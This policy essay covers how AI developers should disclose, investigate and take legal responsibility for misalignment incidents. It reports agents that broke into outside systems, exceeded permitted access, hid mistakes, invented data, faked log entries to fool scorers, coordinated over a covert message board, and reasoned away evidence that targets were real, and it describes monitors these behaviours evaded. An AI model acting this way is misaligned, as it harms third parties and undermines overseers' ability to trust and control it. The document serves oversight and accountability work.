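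A week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had announced a new process for publishing cases of misalignment, which it had promised after its agents took over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but the wiki takeover as something closer to a research finding.

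In OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, the company released reports on six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

1. An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
2. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
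3. A model searched public code for leaked access keys, and then made up earnings figures it could not find.
4. Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing services without asking the user.
5. Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
6. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to the public internet, despite instructions to use only local files.

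Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. If the reviewers decide against publishing a case, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders.

| Track | Target for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

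Both numerical targets measure the time to publication, but Fried and Sabin don't say when either period starts. It could start when an employee flags the case or when the reviewers choose a track. Suppose an employee flags a case on Monday 1 March 2027 and the reviewers mark it ready for disclosure two weeks later. Six business days would end on 9 March if counted from the flag, but on 23 March if counted from the reviewers' decision. Neither count would include the time before anyone noticed the problem. One of the public uploads took place in October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published its report.

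Neither target covers how soon OpenAI will notify victims. The Medicare breach, which involved a third party, would probably have gone on the longest track. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it should normally do so for incidents on that track.

The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI says it introduced the framework because decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the leading laboratories can examine (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Several of the six incidents hurt nobody outside the company, and no reporting law clearly required OpenAI to disclose them.

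A fair public account should also let readers check its main claims. In the Medicare case, people still disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Bot Mutiny reports that the news site The Record analyzed archived versions of the portal and found that the portal's own code sent statistics queries to a system open to guests. Some of what the agent did may therefore have been normal use, but OpenAI later said that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials, which suggests that it went further. When The Record published its analysis, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Releasing them, with passwords and details of unfixed flaws removed, would help settle the question.

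### Publishing before a weakness is fixed

The main argument against early publication is that it can help attackers. If OpenAI had published the full details of the Medicare flaw on 12 August, criminals could have used them to run instructions on a government server. That risk was a reason to withhold the technique from the public, but it made telling Services Australia more urgent. Another attacker could have found the same way in during the five weeks before the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

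A developer can often warn others without helping attackers by publishing in two steps. It might first write: "In June one of our agents gained unauthorised access to a government statistics service. We have told the agency and are helping it secure the system. We will publish the technical details once it has done so." This leaves out the agency's name and the method but still alerts other developers to check their own records. Anthropic announced its July break-ins without naming the companies involved. A first notice may have to be vaguer if an attacker could easily guess the victim.

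The victim should have a say in when a breach is announced, but should not be able to delay the announcement indefinitely. Documents described by Information Age show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A victim can reasonably ask for a few days to secure a server or prepare answers for patients, but not for a delay until a politically convenient week. Software researchers often set a limit, commonly 90 days, after which they publish a flaw even if the owner has not fixed it. For a flaw in one organisation's website, a few weeks should usually be enough.

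Some weaknesses take longer to fix because many companies share them. If an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used testing software, the developer should first warn the software's maker and then other developers. It should publish the method only after most of them have had time to install a fix. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have no complete fix. In that case, the developer can describe the danger and the safeguards that failed but keep the exact prompts private.

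Many reports of model misbehaviour contain little that attackers can use. A report that a model hid its mistakes during training, for example, does not help anyone break into a network, so a developer has no good security reason to withhold it. OpenAI's process allows security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations to delay publication, and each can be a valid reason. To keep delays from becoming permanent, the company should record a reason and an end date for each one, and someone outside the team responsible for the incident should have to approve any extension.

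## Investigating the incident and reporting what was found

After the first notice, the developer has to find out why the incident happened. It rebuilds the timeline, separates what the model did from what people and systems allowed, and tests the likely explanations. It can then identify the causes, assign fixes and check that they work.

### Rebuilding the timeline

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, 37 days after it linked the attack to its own agents. The report's timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to a shared server that supplied software packages. An investigation limited to the days of the attack would have missed most of the warnings.

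| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff and systems did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on the package server | Gave all the agents the same login for the server |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | A team saw messages and forbidden internet access, but nobody escalated their significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
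| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the server and blocked the known ways in |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and set up a new message board | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not respond until an alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems |

The agents' actions suggest a need for better training and stronger isolation, and the staff's actions suggest a need for clearer rules on who can let a test continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

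The repair in early July failed because it was based on an incomplete explanation. Responders treated the event as a server compromise, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents were working together. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI had closed the routes they had used but had not addressed why they were looking for a route.

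### Testing explanations by rerunning the incident

Anthropic's investigation of its four break-ins shows that a first explanation can be wrong. In July the company described three of them as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic believed them. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

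Its investigators read the models' written reasoning, interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the models questions, examined their internal activity and reran edited transcripts. The most revealing tests were on Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not recognise real systems | Show each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context | The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly did so in only 1% of its actions |
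| It acted only because it thought nothing was real | Add strong hints that the internet was real | It acknowledged the possibility more often but took the actions about as often |
| Nothing would have stopped it | State outright that the target was on the public internet | It never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Its own earlier actions carried it along | Remind it which systems it may touch | It stopped 90% of the time straight after the reminder, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old |

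Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way, reading evidence so as to justify carrying on, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

These experiments are limited because the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic has only briefly examined the fourth incident, from January.

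Anthropic also made a mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the internet access to a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding led to the setup and that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

But isolation would not have made the models less reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, although adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning.

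### A framework for naming causes

Investigators need a consistent way to sort causes if they want to compare incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and identify the records needed to test each. Applied to the Mythos 5 incident, the framework gives roughly this analysis:

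| Type of cause | What it covers | In the Mythos 5 incident | Records that help test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions and the software around the model | Training had left the model prone to recklessness | Training documents and access to the same model version |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular case | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and did not name the permitted targets | The prompt, network settings and details of the tools |
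| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly | The model explained away signs that its targets were real | The full activity log, including written reasoning |

The framework helps assign fixes, because different people control different causes. For example, Anthropic can change the training, and its contractor can close the network connection. Some causes fit two categories. A missing list of permitted targets could be a fault in one prompt or in the template for every test. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category best helps find a remedy.

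The framework is less suited to management failures. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. The decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue does not clearly fit any of their own three categories. Investigators should add a fourth category for the company's own decisions. Otherwise, in the final report, they may blame the agent and the network for something a manager could have stopped.

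### Two investigations of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as the company's report.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside lawyers and advisers including the security company CrowdStrike | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
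| Scope | Events from April to July, their causes, the response and planned fixes | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, for dates OpenAI chose: 26 June to 13 July |
| Access | The company's own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Duration | About five weeks to publication | Six days on site, over three visits |
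| Main findings | Inadequate isolation, impossible tasks, and training that had rewarded similar behaviour | About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Left open | How the company's procedures shaped its response to the early warnings, which it was still reviewing | How training produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes were adequate |
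| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR wrote it, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Both investigations found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The test's creators, cited by METR, give a higher estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which method an agent had used.

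OpenAI describes the models as looking to Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' reason to do this, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

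OpenAI's and METR's accounts of concealment are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR found false entries in at least 96 of its transcripts (about 7%), where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All were small tests, and the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because the state laws can require a report of deception even when nobody is hurt.

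METR could not settle every question. The research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents was unavailable, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out the kind of reruns Anthropic used. METR also depended on OpenAI for data. On its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It received a set covering most of the agents on the message board only on its third visit. Until then, METR had mistaken part of a leading agent's name for a phase of a project.

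The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The reading agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not notice them lying deliberately but could not rule it out. An investigator should use a different model where possible, preferably from another developer. If the transcripts are too secret to send to a competitor, the investigator could run a downloadable model on the company's premises.

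OpenAI had the power to redact METR's public report. METR's private report included over 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word in the public one. METR kept the right to state whether important information was missing, and it found no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. One of the marked redactions concerned how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

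### Assigning and checking fixes

Each cause in a final report should have a fix, a named owner, a completion date and a test. OpenAI's plan covers many causes, including network access, monitoring, training and incident response. One of its clearest fixes addresses the decision to continue in June. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. An overseer can check whether they do by asking for the times of recent alerts and pauses. A promise to improve the coverage of alignment training is harder to check.

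OpenAI also tested how some safeguards would have performed in the incident. It says its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose and adjusted the safeguards after learning what had happened. A stronger test would use incidents that the safeguards' designers had not seen.

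When Anthropic tried new monitors on its own break-ins, one type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A developer that relies on such a monitor needs another that judges the model's actions separately from its reasoning. The developer should also repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, since a fix that works on one version may fail on the next.

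### Interim and final reports

The EU Code of Practice sets the clearest schedule for reporting findings. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks, which serve as interim reports, and a final report within 60 days after it resolves the incident. In the invented theft of model weights, the developer sent its first notice on 14 January 2027, so the first interim report would be due by 11 February. If the developer resolved the incident on 1 March, the final report would be due by 30 April.

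The final report adds the last two items on the Code's list, which are the root cause analysis and related patterns from monitoring. For the Hugging Face breach, those patterns would include the message board in May and the compromised server in June.

A theft of weights may be difficult to declare resolved, because the developer cannot be sure that no copies remain. The developer and the AI Office should agree early on what will count as resolved, such as replacing every exposed password and ending the search for copies. Otherwise the interim reports could continue indefinitely without a final one.

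For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, retraining a faulty model without first saving a copy could make it impossible to reproduce the incident.

California, New York and Illinois require much less. Amending the first notice is optional, and the reporting clauses do not require an investigation, a root cause analysis or a final report. California does hold a large developer to its own safety framework, including the part on responding to incidents. If the developer promises a written review within 60 days in that framework, the state could enforce the promise. But a developer that promises little can satisfy the reporting clause with a few sentences and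 never explain the cause. State legislators could fix this by adopting a schedule close to the EU's.

### Who should investigate serious incidents

Developers have strong practical advantages as investigators. They can shut down an agent at once, search their own logs and question the engineers who built the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach within about a day of the alert on 19 July, whereas METR did not arrive until 29 July and then needed OpenAI's staff to explain the data. Developers can also study training methods they would not want an outsider to publish. They sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions too, as when Anthropic replaced its lenient July account with a harsher one in less than six weeks.

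A company that investigates itself chooses which questions to ask. OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes from METR's remit. METR could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not judge whether managers should have stopped the tests in June, which is probably the most important question for a regulator.

Voluntary access can also influence what investigators write. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

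The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, is a useful example. It is independent of the aviation regulator and cannot fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers and technical knowledge, but the board directs the investigation and writes the findings. It also publishes recommendations that the whole industry can use. Its final reports often take a year or more. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, so a similar board for AI would need to publish interim findings within weeks.

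A closer precedent is the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the attackers obtained a key, then told the board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only months later, after repeated questions from the board. If Microsoft alone had investigated, the error might have remained. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A new body would need the legal power to compel evidence and protection from sudden closure.

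Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four break-ins improves on OpenAI's. It gives METR an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information. But such an agreement still requires the developer's consent, which the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to give.

For serious incidents, the best arrangement would divide the work between the developer and an independent team. The developer would contain the incident, preserve the evidence and start its own inquiry immediately. The independent team would arrive within days, set its own questions and have a legal right to records and interviews. The developer could ask the team to leave trade secrets or details useful to attackers out of its report, but the team would decide, and would mark each omission.

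A reasonable starting rule would cover serious near misses, as GovAI proposes, and any case in which an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission or takes administrator control of its developer's systems. Under that rule, outsiders could have started investigating after OpenAI found the compromised server on 5 July, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

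## Confidentiality and legal exposure

A good final report explains what failed, when the company found out and which warnings its engineers had seen. Hoefer points out that these facts could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Existing law keeps most reports away from rivals and attackers but does much less to limit lawsuits and fines.

| Exposure | How a frank report adds to it | Protection today | Remaining risk |
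|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | It may help a victim prove negligence | The state AI laws give victims no new right to sue | Victims can sue under older laws and ask a court for the report |
| Fines | It may show that the developer broke its own safety framework | In the EU, the Code of Practice treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing | Regulators can still investigate and fine |
| Trade secrets | It may reveal how the developer trains or tests models | Exemptions from public-records laws; the EU's confidentiality duty | Officials can pass reports to other government bodies |
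| Dangerous technical detail | An attacker could copy the method | The same rules, plus redactions in published documents | Someone could leak or steal the regulator's copy |
| Antitrust claims | Warnings between rivals can look like collusion | No general exemption for AI safety | Lawyers may advise companies to share less |

Developers' exposure to lawsuits may grow. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Either bill would make it riskier for developers to report incidents frankly, but also riskier to hide an incident that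 might later come to light.

### Who can see a report

California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from its Public Records Act, so journalists, rival developers and other members of the public cannot obtain them just by requesting them. The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

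The exemption does not stop a court from ordering disclosure. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can demand relevant documents from the developer, including its own copy of the report. If California sends a copy to a federal agency, that copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains a similar exemption, which still applies when the state's new office passes a report to another government body. New York's office "may" consider trade secrets and security before passing on a report, whereas California's officials must. The New York office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every incident report directly. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted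 the unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold.

California's redaction rules cover the documents a developer publishes, such as its safety framework and transparency reports. A developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois uses the same wording. Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason, so a developer could not properly redact a failed safety test just because a plaintiff might quote it.

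In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need. Article 55 extends this protection to information submitted by developers of systemic-risk models. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't give the developer immunity, and the AI Office can still investigate the facts in it.

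### Regimes without a safe harbour

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all lack a safe harbour for incident reports. New York and Illinois expressly preserve victims' rights under other laws. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that a large developer in New York may still argue that someone else caused the harm, such as a contractor who set up a faulty test. China comes closer to a safe harbour because it may treat operators that report properly with leniency, but a company cannot count on it.

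According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits could reassure a developer that fears a federal regulator, but they would not bind state attorneys general, foreign regulators or private plaintiffs.

### Sharing with competitors

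Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

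The suit is about the pace of development, so it offers little guidance on whether one developer may warn another of a flaw in its test software. It could still make lawyers more cautious about any contact between the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement reduces the legal risk by limiting what members share and how they use it. A developer can reduce it further by keeping launch dates, prices and training plans out of its warnings.

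### How fear of lawsuits changes what companies write

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how US companies and their lawyers respond to break-ins. Two legal doctrines shape that response. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications about legal advice out of court, and work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical investigators, the company can try to claim both protections for their findings.

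Companies often fail when they claim that reports on their incidents are legally privileged. US courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's to hand over investigators' reports on data breaches. A company can also lose the privilege by showing the findings to an outsider, and US courts disagree about whether this applies when the outsider is a regulator. A developer that sends the EU's AI Office a root cause analysis could therefore face a demand for the same document from a plaintiff in California.

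From 2020 to 2022 the researchers held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (the technicians who reconstruct an attack), insurers, regulators and others. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They later asked participants to check a summary of the findings. They also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but in no more than 25% afterwards.

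Lawyers also limited what investigators wrote and whom they told:

| What lawyers did | Why | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Took findings by phone or in a few slides | A plaintiff cannot demand a report that does not exist | Engineers had no full account to consult later |
| Kept recommendations out of reports | A company that followed three of nine could look negligent after the next break-in | Nobody could check repairs against a list |
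| Edited the wording, in one case allowing "no adjectives, no adverbs" | Plaintiffs would have fewer damaging phrases to quote | Readers could miss how serious a weakness was |
| Joined important discussions and kept the group small | This supported a claim of privilege | Investigators worked more slowly and had less contact with technical staff |

Some lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company had strong security and was unlikely to face a lawsuit. Written reports therefore contain the least information about the worst failures, which other companies most need to understand.

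Regulators had trouble getting documents too. One law firm never gave them any and answered questions only by phone. One regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because most companies no longer wrote them. But a state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted because it could revoke a company's licence, while many lawyers saw little point in complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission.

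Interviews like these cannot show how common each practice is. The researchers recruited heavily from law firms that work with insurers and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who may have more influence at a large AI developer. Morrison Foerster still advises companies to make privilege a priority from the start of their response to a breach, in *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, republished in January 2026. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that lawyers exaggerate the legal risk, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit.

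The study found much less effect on security work done before a break-in. Companies still tested their systems, although some lawyers softened alarming language in the results. If AI developers behave the same way, their incident reports will suffer more than their routine risk reports. An overseer reading a risk report could still ask to see the evaluators' original wording.

There is little direct evidence of how legal exposure affects what AI companies disclose. OpenAI involved outside lawyers in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach and still published a detailed account, though outsiders can't know what advice, if any, the lawyers gave only by phone. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did not file a report with the AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Uncertainty about whether OpenAI had to report the incident may partly explain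 this, so the case is weak evidence that it feared a lawsuit.

### Testing the safe-harbour designs

Suppose an engineer at a large developer opens an internet connection in a test environment and forgets to close it. The company's safety framework requires a check before each test, but nobody does it. An agent gets out and wipes a freight company's booking records, causing an $8 million loss. Suppose also that nobody is hurt and no law requires a report. The developer finds the missed check within two days and must decide whether to tell an overseer.

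The example assumes a 25% chance that the freight company traces the agent and proves negligence if the developer stays silent. The chance rises to 90% if the developer files a frank report, or to 70% if the freight company learns of the incident but cannot use the report in court. If the freight company proves negligence, the developer also pays a $1 million fine for breaking the safety framework. All these figures are invented, and the table ignores legal fees.

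| Developer's choice | Developer's average cost | Victim's average compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $2.25 million | $2 million |
| Report without protection | $8.1 million | $7.2 million |
| Report promptly, with immunity from fines | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Report promptly, with immunity from fines and lawsuits | $0 | $0 |
| Report, with a bar on using the report as evidence | $6.3 million | $5.6 million |
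| File an anonymous or grouped report | $2.25 million | $2 million |

**Immunity for prompt reports** could cover fines alone or lawsuits as well. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. In the example, immunity from fines saves the developer $0.9 million and costs the freight company nothing. Immunity from lawsuits gives the developer a much stronger reason to report, but leaves the freight company with the whole $8 million loss. Aviation's limited immunity for pilots is closer to immunity from fines, because it spares pilots a penalty without cancelling a passenger's claim.

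**A bar on using the report as evidence** does not stop anyone from proving the underlying facts in other ways. The freight company could not quote the developer's report, but it could use network logs, emails and testimony to show that nobody carried out the check. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the law behind CISA's unfinished reporting rule, has such a bar, which covers a report and any document created solely to prepare it. Documents from an investigation that the developer also needs for its own repairs might not be covered.

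Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader privilege, which would cover a company's response to an incident, including discussions among its technical staff, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share its findings with regulators and insurers without losing the privilege. Plaintiffs could still obtain records from before the incident, and companies would have to publish standard facts about what happened. The proposal suits the example well because the evidence of negligence dates from before the agent got out, so it would remain available to plaintiffs.

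They also suggest extending a US rule that stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. The developer could then install an automatic check the next day without worrying that the freight company would use it as evidence of negligence.

**An anonymous or grouped report** leaves the developer no worse off than silence would. The overseer would learn that an agent had got out through a forgotten connection, and could warn other companies. But it could not easily confirm the repair, and the freight company would be no closer to compensation. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might also guess who had filed the report. This design suits near misses better than incidents with a victim, unless the developer must separately notify the victim.

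Of these designs, only full immunity makes a named report cheaper for the developer than silence. With both immunity from fines and the evidence bar, a developer that reports would still pay $5.6 million on average, $3.35 million more than if it said nothing. Most of the cost of reporting here is compensation that the developer owes anyway. A safe harbour that preserves compensation therefore also needs a duty to report and a penalty for concealment.

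With a 25% chance of discovery, that penalty would have to exceed $13.4 million ($3.35 million divided by 0.25), which is far above the three states' maximum for a first violation but within the EU's. A greater chance of discovery, for instance through whistleblowers, would reduce the penalty needed. Kolt and colleagues suggest another way to put money at risk: developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

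### Carelessness and compensation

The main objection to safe harbours is that they excuse carelessness and leave victims to bear the losses. A developer has less reason to check its connections if it knows that reporting promptly will cancel its liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other duties.

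The Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (February 2026), would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would not have to report the incident to qualify. SB 315, which Illinois adopted in July, contains no such protection.

Supporters can reply that a safe harbour can exclude recklessness and leave compensation intact. SB 3444 would exclude recklessness but would not leave compensation intact. Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. Forgetting to close the connection was negligent. If a manager had read a warning about it and continued the test to save time, that could be reckless, and the developer should lose its immunity from fines. In either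 case, the freight company should be able to recover its loss.

Excluding recklessness from protection gives the developer a reason to leave the manager's warning out of its report. That warning may be the most useful fact for an overseer, since it shows that the company needs to improve how it escalates concerns as well as close the connection. Protection should therefore also depend on the report being complete. A developer that knowingly omitted the warning would lose both its immunity and the bar on using its report as evidence. A developer that disclosed the warning might still be fined, but less than if it had hidden it.

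The pilots that GovAI proposes are a sensible next step, since the cybersecurity study did not test whether a safe harbour would bring written reports back. A pilot could count how many reports identify the developer's own mistakes and compare a sample with the original logs. It should also track whether victims recover less money than before.

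## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

A safe harbour may persuade developers to report more frankly, but overseers still have to check whether reports are true and complete. Each of the available methods has gaps.

| Means of checking | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a risk report | Weak arguments, and conclusions the evidence doesn't support | Facts the developer left out of the evidence it supplied |
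| Embedded assessors | Problems in training and internal use, and gaps between private data and public claims | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Audits | Departures from the developer's written rules | Dangers the rules don't cover |
| Bans on false statements | Claims that the developer's own records contradict, once someone obtains the records | Silence and honest mistakes |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Failures that no employee noticed |
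| Comparison with public evidence | Contradictions between documents, and incidents that victims saw | Events that left no trace outside the company |

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The most thorough check so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves overseers less time to react to each new model, and Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as an early warning.

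In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.3.

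In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also thought that describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's public wording, which may have been literally accurate while understating the speed-up.

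METR reached this view with far more access than a reviewer normally gets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff's use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free computing credits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

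The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
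| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is greater. METR judged overall, with most but not all of its team agreeing, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

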